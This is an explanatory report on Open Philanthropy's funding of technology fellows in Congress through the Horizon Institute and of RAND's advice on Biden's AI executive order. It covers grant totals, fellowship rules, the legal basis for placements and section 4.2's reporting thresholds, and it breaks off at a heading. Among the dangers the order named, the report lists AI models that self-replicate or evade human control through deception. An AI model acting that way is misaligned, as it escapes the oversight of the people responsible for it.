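# The 2023 reporting on Open Philanthropy-funded congressional fellows and RAND's part in the AI executive order

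## The organizations, the money and the two news stories

In October and December 2023, the news outlet Politico published two stories about the role of Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that gives away much of a Facebook co-founder's fortune, in American policy on artificial intelligence. The first was about technology fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies whose salaries Open Philanthropy funded. The second was about the RAND Corporation, a research institute that also received money from Open Philanthropy and helped shape Executive Order 14110, President Biden's order on AI.

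Critics saw a conflict of interest, which exists when someone's private interest, or a funder's, could affect a public duty, whether or not it does. Some made the more serious charge of regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the industry it covers instead of the public. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, wrote to federal agencies in 2024 that large AI companies were advancing an "anti-competitive agenda" from inside the administration, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026).

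### The organizations

Open Philanthropy gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its staff research causes and recommend grants, many of which are funded by the couple's foundation, Good Ventures. Good Ventures Foundation's annual tax return, *Form 990-PF*, lists Tuna as president and Moskovitz as secretary and treasurer. For the year to 30 June 2023, it shows about $321 million in grants and $5.9 billion in assets at the year's end. Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025, so accounts of its grants now use either name.

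Moskovitz has publicly identified with effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do the most good they can using evidence and reasoning. Part of the movement gives priority to catastrophic risks from AI, and the RAND gifts and much of the fellowship money come from Open Philanthropy's work on those risks. In the same year that Good Ventures paid RAND, it also paid for malnutrition treatment in Chad, research towards a syphilis vaccine and farm animal welfare campaigns in Brazil. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* is therefore too broad in describing effective altruists in general as people who think careless AI development could end in apocalypse.

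The Horizon Institute for Public Service trains people with technical backgrounds, mostly in AI and biotechnology, and pays them while they work for a year or two in a government office or a think tank. It grew out of an Open Philanthropy project. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder and director, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy (*Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, 2023) that he had no experience of running a nonprofit and no legal entity for the programme, so Open Philanthropy agreed to incubate it while he managed it independently. After one round of fellows, he set up Horizon as a separate organization. The argument for such a body is that government lacks people who understand the technology. *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a recommendation to donors by the charity evaluator Founders Pledge, puts the share of AI PhD graduates who enter government at under 1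 percent. Horizon says it takes no policy positions.

RAND is much older and larger. It began as a research project for the US Air Force in the 1940s and still does much of its work for federal agencies. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a think tank that studies how AI and other new technologies affect national and international security. It launched in 2019 with money from Open Philanthropy.

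Jason Matheny connects these institutions. He worked for years in global health, then directed the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, the US intelligence community's research organization. He founded CSET and led it until he joined the Biden White House, where he held several senior posts between March 2021 and June 2022. He then became RAND's president and chief executive. He also served for a time on Horizon's advisory board. Both Zwetsloot and Horizon's senior director for programs had worked at CSET.

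Open Philanthropy explained why it backed Matheny in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. It considered him unusually attentive to the risks of new technologies and thought he broadly shared its interest in doing as much good as possible for the money. If he left, it would have to reconsider its support. He did leave, and five months later Open Philanthropy gave CSET a further $38.92 million. Open Philanthropy was also concerned that CSET, by drawing attention to AI, could bring on heavy government involvement, "especially regulation", which might be premature and harmful. That concern fits badly with the picture of a funder bent on regulation from the start, but it dates from 2019, well before ChatGPT, and does not settle what the organization wanted in 2023.

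### The grants

Press accounts of the affair rely on a few totals: $2.9 million in seed funding and a later $11.8 million for Horizon, $5.5 million and $10.5 million for RAND, and $97 million for CSET. Most of these can be traced to Open Philanthropy's grant pages. The figure for the larger Horizon grant comes from Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a compilation of tax filings, and the figure for the newest RAND gift comes from Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing* (2026), which copies the funder's database. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* documents another later gift to RAND.

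| Recipient | Date | Amount | Use | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fellows of 2022 and some of their hosts | January 2022 | $2,869,940 | The fellowship that became Horizon's | Open Philanthropy |
| Horizon | 2023 | $11.8 million | Not specified | Grantable |
| RAND | April 2023 | $5.5 million | At Matheny's discretion: technology policy training, research fund | Open Philanthropy |
| RAND | October 2023 | $10.5 million | At Matheny's discretion: the same two, plus RAND's graduate school and a China research center | Open Philanthropy |
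| RAND | 2024 | $2.5 million | At Matheny's discretion: technology policy training, research fund | Open Philanthropy |
| RAND | After July 2024 | $6 million | At Matheny's discretion: Technology and Security Policy Center | Open Philanthropy |
| RAND | May 2025 | $2.5 million | At Matheny's discretion: the same four uses as in October 2023 | Good Ventures |
| RAND | September 2025 | $10 million | AI evaluation and testing | Longterm Wiki |
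| CSET | January 2019 | $55 million | Launch, over five years | Open Philanthropy |
| CSET | January 2021 | $8 million | General support | Open Philanthropy |
| CSET | August 2021 | $38.92 million | General support, over three years | Open Philanthropy |

Horizon does not seem to have received the $2.9 million that the Washington Examiner calls its initial seed funding. Open Philanthropy's page describes grants to individual fellows and some of their host organizations, plus the programme's running costs. Consistent with this, the Good Ventures return lists payments to individuals under a technology policy fellowship, $114,050 in one case and $61,240 in another, and $92,000 to the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, for fellowships for AI experts. Horizon's own start-up money came later, in what Zwetsloot called launch grants.

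Horizon spent $2.66 million in its first year as an independent nonprofit, so the $11.8 million grant equalled more than four years of spending at that rate. Grantable lists $30.1 million from eleven grantmakers between 2022 and 2024, about 39 percent of it from Good Ventures. The next two on the list, the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, pass on money for other donors, whom the filings do not identify.

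The $10.5 million gift to RAND is usually dated to October 2023, but Good Ventures' tax return lists a payment of exactly that amount to RAND in the year that ended on 30 June. There may have been two gifts of the same size, but more likely October is when the award was formally made or published, and RAND already had the money months before the executive order. The return also lists payments to RAND of $10 million and $666,667, all as general support. Good Ventures paid RAND about $26.7 million that year, well above the $16 million from the April and October gifts.

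Matheny had discretion over five of the RAND gifts in the table, worth $27 million together, so he could decide what the money paid for within any terms the donor attached. Judging by its grant pages, Open Philanthropy did not pay for a particular study or piece of advice, but it did choose Matheny to direct the spending. On its page for the April 2023 gift, it praises his earlier work at the intelligence research agency, at CSET and in the White House, and classes the gift under potential risks from advanced AI. The database entry for the September 2025 gift lists its purpose as AI evaluation and testing, but does not show whether Matheny had the same discretion over it.

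The Washington Examiner's $97 million total for CSET is also about $5 million too low, since the three grants come to $101.92 million. *CSET Receives $42 Million Grant, Set to Self Fund Through 2025*, an article in Georgetown's student newspaper, The Hoya, gives the August 2021 grant as $42 million. Adding that to the first $55 million produces exactly $97 million, so the Examiner's total probably rounds up that grant and omits the $8 million grant of January 2021. Either way, Open Philanthropy supplied nearly all of CSET's money in those years, though The Hoya names two smaller donors, one of them the Hewlett Foundation.

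### Licensing and reporting

The grants drew more notice because Congress was deciding what sort of AI law to write. Under licensing, a developer needs the government's permission to train or release certain AI models. Under a reporting requirement, the developer must give the government information, such as safety test results, but can proceed without approval.

The difference matters for competition because a licence can keep a firm out of the market, and a company with lawyers and safety staff will meet the conditions more easily than a start-up. Opponents of licensing therefore suspected that the biggest AI companies would gain from it. Supporters replied that a report filed after a dangerous model is in use comes too late to prevent harm.

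In autumn 2023 senators were discussing whether to license advanced AI models. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee in May that a new agency should license the most capable models. In September the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley of Missouri, published a framework for legislation under which an independent body would issue such licences. The same month the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened a series of listening sessions on AI with technology executives. In *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, published in Fortune's AI newsletter, Lazzaro (2023) recalled critics' objection that senators were hearing mostly from people who stood to profit.

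Executive Order 14110 required developers of a "dual-use foundation model" to tell the government about their training plans and safety tests, but it did not require them to get a licence. The order used the term for a broadly capable AI model that could pose serious risks to security or public safety. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

### Two stories in ten weeks

Politico's first story appeared on 13 October 2023. Biden signed the executive order on 30 October. On 17 November OpenAI's board fired Altman, and he returned within a week after most of the staff threatened to leave. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to remove him, worked at CSET and had been an analyst at Open Philanthropy, so the crisis drew public attention to effective altruism and the people around it. Politico's second story appeared on 15–16 December.

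The first story ran five weeks before OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. Suspicion of Open Philanthropy's role in Washington therefore predated the dismissal, although the dismissal gave it a much larger audience. By the time the second story ran, many readers had just watched a boardroom fight that the press was explaining in terms of effective altruism.

Lazzaro's newsletter, published four days after the first story, relays its main claims. Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Schumer's three chief partners on AI legislation, Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had such a fellow working on AI or a related issue. So did Blumenthal, whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Others worked at the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security and for the House Science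 and Senate Commerce committees. The story described these fellows as part of a network that pressed Washington to focus on AI's long-term risks, and critics feared that this would distract Congress from rules that would affect technology firms sooner. Many of Politico's sources called the arrangement a conflict of interest. Lazzaro herself called the influence covert, although Open Philanthropy's grant page names all fifteen fellows of the 2022 group and their hosts, including Heinrich's office.

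The second story's central claim was that RAND had helped shape the White House's executive order while Open Philanthropy was one of RAND's funders. The Washington Examiner, in its profile of Horizon, makes the broader claim that RAND "significantly influenced" the Biden administration's AI policy. It quotes Matheny, RAND's president, as telling an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had informed new export controls on advanced chips and "a key executive action expected from the White House next week". The timing fits the order of 30 October. The quotation is good evidence that Matheny believed RAND had contributed, but because he was speaking to his own staff, it is weak evidence of how much RAND's work shaped the order.

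## How a privately funded fellow comes to work in Congress

The fellows in Politico's first story had come to Washington through a programme that Open Philanthropy launched in 2021 and Horizon later took over. In its call for applicants, Open Philanthropy offered training, help finding a host and a full salary to people who knew about AI or biotechnology and wanted to try policy work. The host could be a congressional office, an executive branch office or a think tank. Applications closed on 15 September 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out and two years before Blumenthal and Hawley published their licensing framework.

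How much a funder could influence policy through such a programme depends on who made each decision. Under the 2021 plan, the programme, the fellow and the host each had a part in those decisions.

| Stage | Open Philanthropy | The fellow | The host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Chose the group, with help from outside advisers | Applied | No stated role |
| Training | Set the content, with a partner for the congressional group | Took part | No stated role |
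| Matching | Gave advice, coaching and introductions | Chose where to apply and which offer to take | Accepted or refused |
| Pay | Paid, directly or through another organization | Received a salary and money for benefits | Got a full-time worker whom someone else funded |
| Renewal | Had to agree | Had to agree | Had to agree |

### Selection, training and matching

Open Philanthropy had the most control at the start, when it looked for people whose interests, experience or expertise bore on the "long-term societal impacts" of AI, biosecurity and related technologies, which it counted among its top priorities. Applicants did not have to support any policy, and an engineer with no opinion about catastrophic risk could have qualified. But they did have to submit a personal statement, an essay and a statement of motivation. People who already worried about AI's long-term effects were also more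 likely to apply, which is one way a funder can shape a group's outlook without telling its members what to think.

Applicants for congressional placements needed several years of work experience and demonstrated expertise in a relevant technology, but they did not need a background in policy. Open Philanthropy also wanted them to be happy working on several issues at once. Fellows' duties could include researching policy, preparing for hearings, building coalitions and drafting legislation.

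The congressional group was to train full time in Washington for three weeks in January 2022, with a partner organization that Open Philanthropy did not name. The other fellows would train remotely for about seven hours a week over eight weeks, with one weekend in Washington. The lessons covered writing, analysis, how government works and how to choose a host.

Candidates for congressional placements then had three weeks to find an office. Open Philanthropy would discuss the options with each of them, put them in touch with current and former staff, coach them for interviews and introduce them to hiring managers. It could not make an office take anyone, and a candidate who found no host left the programme.

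Congressional offices could refuse a fellow, but demand for fellows weakened that check. Open Philanthropy cited two older programmes as evidence that nearly all its candidates would find a place. TechCongress, a nonprofit that places technologists in Congress, received seven offers for each fellow it selected in 2020. In 2019, 100 offices were interested in the 30 congressional fellows of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a scientific society. A candidate with several offers could choose the office with the most say over AI.

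Open Philanthropy planned to pay some fellows itself, through what it called a scholarship grant, and others through a think tank or partner organization, depending mainly on what the host required. While working for the host, fellows would receive mentoring and meet regularly with one another and with senior policy figures.

A congressional placement lasted twelve months and could be extended for a second year only if Open Philanthropy, the fellow and the host all agreed, so the funder could refuse an extension that the office wanted. Anyone from the 2022 group who was still a fellow in Congress in October 2023 must have had their placement renewed. Horizon was probably running the programme by then, and there is no public account of whether Open Philanthropy had a say in the renewals.

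### What changed under Horizon

After the programme moved to Horizon, Open Philanthropy no longer took part in the formal decisions, though it remained a large donor. Zwetsloot, who had managed the programme from the beginning, continued to lead it, and its stages stayed much the same. In his interview with The Chronicle of Philanthropy, he described roughly ten weeks of part-time training, a search for a host and then the placement. A fellow could spend the first year at a think tank and the second in Congress, or the other way round.

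Horizon's later recruiting puts less weight on the long term. In its call for the 2027 group, included in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), Horizon seeks people with expertise in AI, biotechnology or another emerging technology and does not mention long-term effects. It selects fellows using written questions, interviews, reference checks and a short paid work test. Zwetsloot told Schneider in *Doing Big Things in Policy* that Horizon tries to select for ambition and "public service motivation". These are Horizon's own descriptions of what it looks for. It has not published a comparison of the people it accepted with those it turned down, which would be better evidence.

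Horizon has raised its fellows' pay. In 2023 most fellows had a base salary of $105,000, and junior fellows, mostly recent graduates, had $70,000. For 2027 the figures are $130,000 and $78,000, and a new class of senior fellows, typically with at least twelve years of experience, will get $190,000 or more. All fellows also receive $17,000 towards benefits. Zwetsloot told the Chronicle in 2023 that Horizon did not want to pay so much that it attracted people who would later refuse a government salary. The senior salaries may do that. Senior fellows will also have more influence, since Horizon expects them to lead projects and advise senior decision-makers. Junior fellows can go only to think tanks.

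Fellows still have more control than hosts over matching. According to the 2027 call, fellows decide which hosts to approach, most receive more than one offer, and nearly all find a place. Once they start, their work is, in Horizon's words, "fully supervised and directed" by the host. A second term is possible, but the call doesn't specify who must approve it.

### Where the fellows worked

The placements that Lazzaro relayed from Politico were close to the centre of the debate, and included the offices of Blumenthal and of Schumer's three partners on AI legislation. The matching process would have produced similar placements without a plan, because people who want to work on AI apply to the offices that handle it, and those offices most need the help. Either way, a group of people whom one funder had chosen, or had paid others to choose, gained access to the senators who led on the subject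 by working for them.

By autumn 2025, Horizon had since placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, according to the Washington Examiner. Others had gone to the White House, the Departments of Defense and Commerce, and think tanks including the conservative Heritage Foundation. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party has also hosted fellows. This spread makes it hard to call the programme partisan. It has less bearing on the charge that the fellows draw attention to certain AI risks, because members of either party can take up those risks.

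### The legal basis

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets federal agencies take on staff temporarily from universities, nonprofits and other governments. Lazzaro and the Washington Examiner both attribute the fellows' placements to this Act, on Capitol Hill as well as in the executive branch, but its text does not support the claim about Capitol Hill. The Act defines a federal agency as an executive agency, a military department, a court or one of several named bodies, including the Library of Congress and the Congressional Budget Office. The government's personnel office can add similar legislative-branch agencies. The definition does not name the House, the Senate, their committees or their members' offices.

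The Act therefore allows a nonprofit's employee to work at the Department of Defense, but it is probably not the basis for a fellow's work in Heinrich's office. Congress has its own rules. Under Senate Rule 41, a person on an outside payroll must agree in writing to follow the Senate's code of conduct before working full time for an office for more than ninety days in a year. The House's handbook for members describes a fellow as someone on an established mid-career education programme who is still paid by a sponsoring employer. TechCongress says in a recruiting notice on the job board Diversify Tech that congressional ethics rules are the baseline for fellowships like its own, and that it goes well beyond them.

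Senate offices are used to such fellows. The U.S. Senate's *Congressional Fellowships and Internships* (2026) lists programmes run by outside bodies, with sponsors ranging from the Society for Research in Child Development to the Sikh American Legal Defense and Education Fund. Someone who wanted to stop private funders from paying congressional fellows would probably have to change each chamber's rules, because tightening the 1970 Act would affect only the agencies.

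### Ben Buchanan at the White House

The Act did apply to Ben Buchanan, who directed a project on AI and cybersecurity at CSET. While Matheny was at the White House, he used the Act to bring Buchanan in to help with AI policy. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed the university at the end of each month. The case became public in April 2026, when the Washington Examiner reported on documents it had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act.

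Donors pay the salary of a Horizon fellow in a Senate office, whereas taxpayers covered Buchanan's by reimbursing the university that paid him. The documents, as the Examiner describes them, do not show Open Philanthropy paying for his work in the White House, but they do show that a former head of CSET recruited Buchanan, a senior colleague there, and that he stayed on the payroll of a university whose think tank relied on one funder. An official with such a tie might hesitate to displease that funder, which raises the question of a conflict of interest even if he never did.

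The Examiner's headline goes further and credits a nonprofit with shaping the administration's AI policy. The article relies largely on Buchanan's role in restricting exports of advanced chips to China. The news outlet Semafor called him one of the key architects of those restrictions. The Examiner links them to Anthropic, an AI company in which Moskovitz had invested, because Anthropic later sent a letter urging the Trump administration to keep export controls. But Anthropic sent the letter in 2025, more than two years after the Biden administration announced its first chip restrictions in October 2022. The letter shows that Anthropic supported the policy, but not that the company or Moskovitz obtained it.

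Buchanan told the Examiner that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He added that Trump had used the same authority to hire AI experts. The Examiner conceded that his ties to CSET did not mean that its donors dictated his views, since donors often support people who already agree with them. Influence more likely came through the choice of people. Open Philanthropy had backed an institution led by someone whose judgement it trusted, and that leader then chose a colleague on the same basis.

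### Stretton's objection and Horizon's replies

Tim Stretton directs the congressional oversight initiative at the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group. He called it a conflict of interest for the AI industry to be "inserting its staffers into Congress", where they might write the rules for their own field. The Washington Examiner quotes him in its profile of Horizon and puts his argument more generally, saying that fellows should not work on policies in which their funder has an interest.

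The claim about industry is overstated. Blumenthal's fellow came straight from OpenAI, and some others had worked at large AI companies, but those companies were not paying them to be in Congress. Horizon says it accepts no corporate or government money, according to a summary on fundsforNGOs, a website about grants. Zwetsloot, who had worked for OpenAI as a contractor for a few months, told the Chronicle that working at an AI company does not make someone its supporter, and that some former employees are among its critics.

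The more general version is harder to answer, because Open Philanthropy openly had an interest in AI policy. Horizon has mostly replied that fellows get no instructions. In 2023 Zwetsloot said that Horizon took no policy positions and taught none to its fellows, and that the fellows and their hosts set the agenda. He also cited Horizon's policy of turning down prospective donors who appear to want to use the fellowship to influence "specific policy outcomes". In 2025 Horizon told the Examiner that its fellows and donors came from across the political spectrum and that each fellow's work was "entirely driven by their host organization". Horizon has also said that it does not screen applicants for ideology.

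These assurances address the crudest charge well, that a donor could order a fellow to insert a clause in a bill. They address less well the charge that a funder can shape policy by choosing who works on it. A donor who only wants more people in Washington to think about catastrophic AI risk is not asking for a specific policy outcome, so the fundraising policy would probably allow the gift. A programme can also recruit through networks in which one outlook is common without ever asking about ideology.

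Zwetsloot's claim that relations with Open Philanthropy were "really hands-off" from the beginning also needs qualifying. He may well have run the project without interference, but Open Philanthropy issued the 2021 call under its own name, tied the programme to its priorities, expected to pay some fellows directly and reserved a say in renewals. Horizon's independence after 2022 is easier to defend than that of the programme it inherited.

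The Examiner quotes an unnamed source close to Horizon who had socialized with the fellows and found a wide range of opinion, including scepticism about effective altruism and export controls. This is weak evidence, because the source is anonymous and friendly to Horizon. The article also reports that some fellows have published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI and against heavy regulation of it. Those essays are better evidence that fellows don't have to share a single view, though they don't show how common such dissent is.

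### Older programmes with the same design

Stretton's principle would also apply to fellowships that few people in Washington find alarming. Travis Moore, a former House aide, founded TechCongress and modelled it on a fellowship in which the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a health philanthropy with a clear interest in health policy, pays medical professionals to spend a year working on Capitol Hill. According to Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes*, which traces this history, TechCongress has placed 140 technologists.

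TechCongress places its fellows in much the same way as Horizon. It selects them, gives them an orientation and then has them interview with the offices and committees they would like to join, according to its *Fellowship Recruitment and Selections*. Fellows in the American Political Science Association's congressional programme also use their orientation to plan their search for a placement, according to APSA's *fellowship faqs*. TechCongress and Horizon fellows have also toured the Capitol together, according to a TechCongress report on its 2026 orientation.

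Their subjects overlap too. In June 2023, a few months before Politico's story, TechCongress placed a technologist with the majority staff of the House Science Committee, to work on AI research and standards among other things, and an AI researcher with the Senate's homeland security committee (*Announcing our June 2023 Fellows' Placements*, 2023). The House Science Committee also had an Open Philanthropy-funded fellow. Zwetsloot told Schneider that Horizon was the first such programme to focus specifically on AI and emerging technology. That may be true of its focus, but Horizon was not the first to send AI specialists to Congress.

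The comparison shows that Horizon used an established route into Congress. The objection still stands, because a common practice can give funders too much access. Open Philanthropy's position in 2023 was also unusual because it had stated views about which dangers of AI mattered most, and the fellows it funded worked in offices that were then deciding what kind of AI law to propose. A foundation that pays for a doctor to spend a year in Congress may be in the same position when Congress is considering a health bill, but nobody has shown that the AAAS or TechCongress had a comparable stake in the bills of autumn 2023.

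### Effects on legislation

Fellows do substantive work. Victoria Houed, a TechCongress fellow in the House Speaker's office, told Roll Call that she had worked on a bill to extend broadband and helped write an antitrust report on digital markets. Another fellow, Lars Erik Schonander, helped the Senate Small Business Committee draw up proposals to renew a multibillion-dollar research programme. Houed also found that a good idea counts for little in Congress without the backing of a member who is in the leadership, on the right committee or long in office. Fellows have no such standing, so they have to work through these members.

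The most direct evidence about Horizon's fellows comes from two profiles that the Washington Examiner found on the institute's website. One woman at the House Foreign Affairs Committee had done work "supporting export controls". A data scientist at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that administers those controls, had studied whether the controls could reduce risks from combining AI and biology. Both received offers to stay in government. The profiles show that fellows worked on a policy many effective altruists favour, but they do not identify any decision that would have gone differently without the fellows.

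The example closest to an actual bill involves Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who had hosted a Horizon fellow. In August 2025 he introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying the most advanced chips. Senators had added it to their version of the annual defence bill by the time the Examiner wrote about it. While the fellow was in Banks's office, the office had drafted letters with the staff of Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, about the chipmaker Nvidia's relationship with China. Banks's office did not respond when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped to shape the bill.

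The order of events is not enough to tell whether the fellow drafted the bill or had any part in it. An office that already wanted tighter controls on chips would be more likely to take on a technology fellow and more attractive to a fellow who cared about the subject. National security hawks support such controls for reasons unrelated to effective altruism, and Warren's interest in Nvidia shows that the concern extended beyond Banks's staff. Establishing the fellow's influence would require drafts, emails or testimony from people in the office, none of which is public.

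The programmes mostly measure their success by their alumni's careers. Horizon says that over 90 percent of its alumni have moved into full-time policy or government jobs, and the charity evaluator Founders Pledge cites Horizon's record of securing senior positions for experts when recommending it to donors. TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025) counts only full-time congressional staff, and reports that 30 of the programme's first 130 fellows took such jobs, with five more following in 2025. Any lasting effect that a privately funded fellowship has on policy probably comes from these jobs, because former fellows can work on the same issues for years after the donor stops paying them, as ordinary employees whose salaries draw no attention.

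### Why offices accept the help

Offices take these fellows because Congress employs few people with the same knowledge. Moore estimated in *Written Testimony before the Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress* (2021) that fewer than twenty of nearly 3,500 legislative staff had a background and training in technology. When he was an aide facing a hard vote, he looked for someone in Congress who could explain how companies and agencies make data anonymous. He found nobody, so he asked a technology company's lobbyist.

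The shortage has outlasted the boom in AI legislation. No House member appears to have a personal staffer who works only on AI (Irwin, 2026, *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer*). Moran, a Texas Republican, is recruiting what looks to be the first, for the Congress that begins in January 2027. In other offices, staffers handle AI alongside other issues, and the technical knowledge comes mainly from committee staff, most of whom the majority party hires. Members in the minority, or without a seat on the right committee, have less access to that knowledge. Irwin's count covers House members' personal staff, not the Senate offices central to the 2023 story, but the same pressures apply in the Senate.

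Congressional offices without their own experts rely on outsiders, and outsiders other than fellows have interests too. AI companies offer briefings that favour their own positions, as Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* points out. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI together spent $6 million on lobbying, Google $16.5 million and Meta $26 million. A fellow who works in an office for a year under its supervision is arguably easier to hold to account than a visiting lobbyist. But it is obvious whom a lobbyist represents, while people who do not know who pays a fellow can mistake the fellow for a regular member of staff.

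Kevin Kosar, who studies Congress at the American Enterprise Institute, told Transformer that privately funded technology fellowships are broadly positive, particularly if they persuade skilled people to stay in government. He also asked why Congress relies on outsiders for expertise "when the legislative branch can just hire it itself". Zwetsloot had similarly told the Chronicle in 2023 that fellowships were not a long-term solution and that government needed in-house capacity.

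Congress once had more technical advice of its own. From 1972 the Office of Technology Assessment advised committees, under a board of legislators from both parties, and it produced about 750 reports before Congress abolished it in the 1990s. A team at the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, took on part of that work in 2019 and has grown from 49 people to more than 100, though Kosar does not regard it as a full replacement. The old office cost $22 million a year when it closed, or about $45 million in today's money. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that runs its own AI policy fellowship and has hosted Horizon fellows, estimates that a modern equivalent would cost closer to $100 million a year. Good Ventures' 2023 grant to Horizon was about an eighth of that estimate.

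## What RAND contributed to the executive order

Advice to the White House is much harder to trace than a fellowship, which has a named fellow, a named host and usually a named donor. An agency normally has to publish a draft regulation and take comments, but a president can sign an executive order without doing either, so the public rarely learns who first suggested a clause. The papers that RAND sent to the White House about Executive Order 14110 do not appear to be public. The evidence of RAND's contribution consists of a few acknowledgements by RAND, Politico's reporting, and the resemblance between the order and advice that RAND staff gave publicly.

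### What RAND acknowledged and what Politico reported

RAND has acknowledged that it gave advice. Matheny told his staff in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed" the coming executive action. A RAND spokesperson later described the work as initial recommendations for some of the order's provisions, according to a letter that Cruz sent to Matheny on 13 September 2024, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). Cruz dismissed that description as an attempt to play the work down. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) quotes a vaguer statement from a RAND spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, that RAND researches important topics and shares its research with policymakers.

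Politico reported a larger role for RAND. According to Cruz's summary of the story, RAND's senior information scientist and some of his colleagues gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4, which deals with safety and security. Jeff Alstott, who had worked on technology policy in the Biden White House before he joined RAND, held that job title. Cruz does not identify anyone who had seen the drafts or say how much of their wording survived.

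Both accounts could be true. A recommendation can take the form of draft clauses, and officials may use a substantial draft only as a starting point. The important difference between them is how much of RAND's wording reached the final order, which only the drafts would show.

Some later accounts go beyond this evidence. DailyAI wrote that RAND's consulting included drafting "the final documents", without citing a source. Cruz told Matheny that he had "openly admitted" RAND's help in drafting the order. But Matheny was speaking at an internal meeting, and in the remark quoted by the Washington Examiner, he claimed only that RAND's analyses had informed the action. That could mean only that officials had read RAND's work. Liberty Nation, a conservative commentary site, relayed criticism that the administration was relying mainly on "one tech company", but RAND is not a tech company.

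### What section 4.2 required

Section 4 is the longest part of the order (Dougall and Ostrowski, 2024, *What's in Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence?*). It covers topics from the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure to labels for AI-generated images. The argument over RAND is mostly about subsection 4.2, which contains the reporting requirement. *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce ninety days, until late January 2024, to start requiring reports from two groups.

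One group was companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. They had to keep the government informed about their training plans and how they protected the training process from sophisticated attackers. They also had to report who owned and held the model's weights and how the weights were protected. Weights are the numerical parameters that determine a model's responses, and anyone who steals them can run the model.

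These companies also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous abilities, along with any safety measures they had taken. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, was to write guidance for the tests. Until it did, companies had to hand over the results of any testing they had done on four dangers:

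- help for non-state groups in developing, acquiring or using biological weapons
- the discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities
- the use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events
- self-replication, in which a model makes or spreads copies of itself

This interim rule applied to tests that a company had already chosen to run. It did not oblige anyone to run them.

The other group was anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a potential large-scale computing cluster, meaning linked computers powerful enough to train such a model. They had to report the cluster's existence, location and computing power.

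The order defined a dual-use foundation model as one that was trained on broad data, generally without human labelling, had at least tens of billions of parameters and was useful in a wide range of contexts. The model also had to perform very well at tasks that posed a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it did. The order's examples were making it much easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to block the dangerous uses.

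A developer cannot easily tell before training whether a model will be this capable. The order therefore directed the Commerce Department to set technical conditions for reporting and supplied thresholds to use in the meantime. These thresholds are based on the number of operations a computer performs during training. An operation is an elementary calculation, such as multiplying two numbers.

| Subject to reporting | Interim threshold |
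|---|---|
| AI models in general | More than 10^26 operations in training |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations in training |
| Computing clusters | A theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second, in one data centre, with network links faster than 100 gigabits a second |

The general threshold of 10^26 operations was high for its time. Six weeks before the order, Alstott told a Senate subcommittee that this was several times more than any earlier AI system had needed (*Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, 2023). By his account, then, the threshold covered no model that already existed. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, enough to meet that part of the definition, but its training took about 3 × 10^23 operations, less than 1/300 of the threshold. The biological threshold was a thousand times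 lower than the general one, presumably because models that learn from genetic or protein sequences can become dangerous at a much smaller size.

A cluster at the order's threshold of 10^20 operations a second would take about 11.6 days at full speed to reach the general model threshold of 10^26 operations. Actual training takes longer because chips spend part of their time waiting for data; at 40 percent of the theoretical maximum, it would take about 29 days. At full speed, the same cluster would reach the biological threshold of 10^23 operations in about 17 minutes.

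Section 4.2 also directed the Commerce Department to propose regulations requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign person who used their machines to train a large model that could help with malicious cyber activity. Foreign firms that resold American cloud services would have to check their customers' identities. The order based these rules on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives the president economic powers in a declared national emergency. It based the reporting requirement for American developers on a different law.

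### The Defense Production Act

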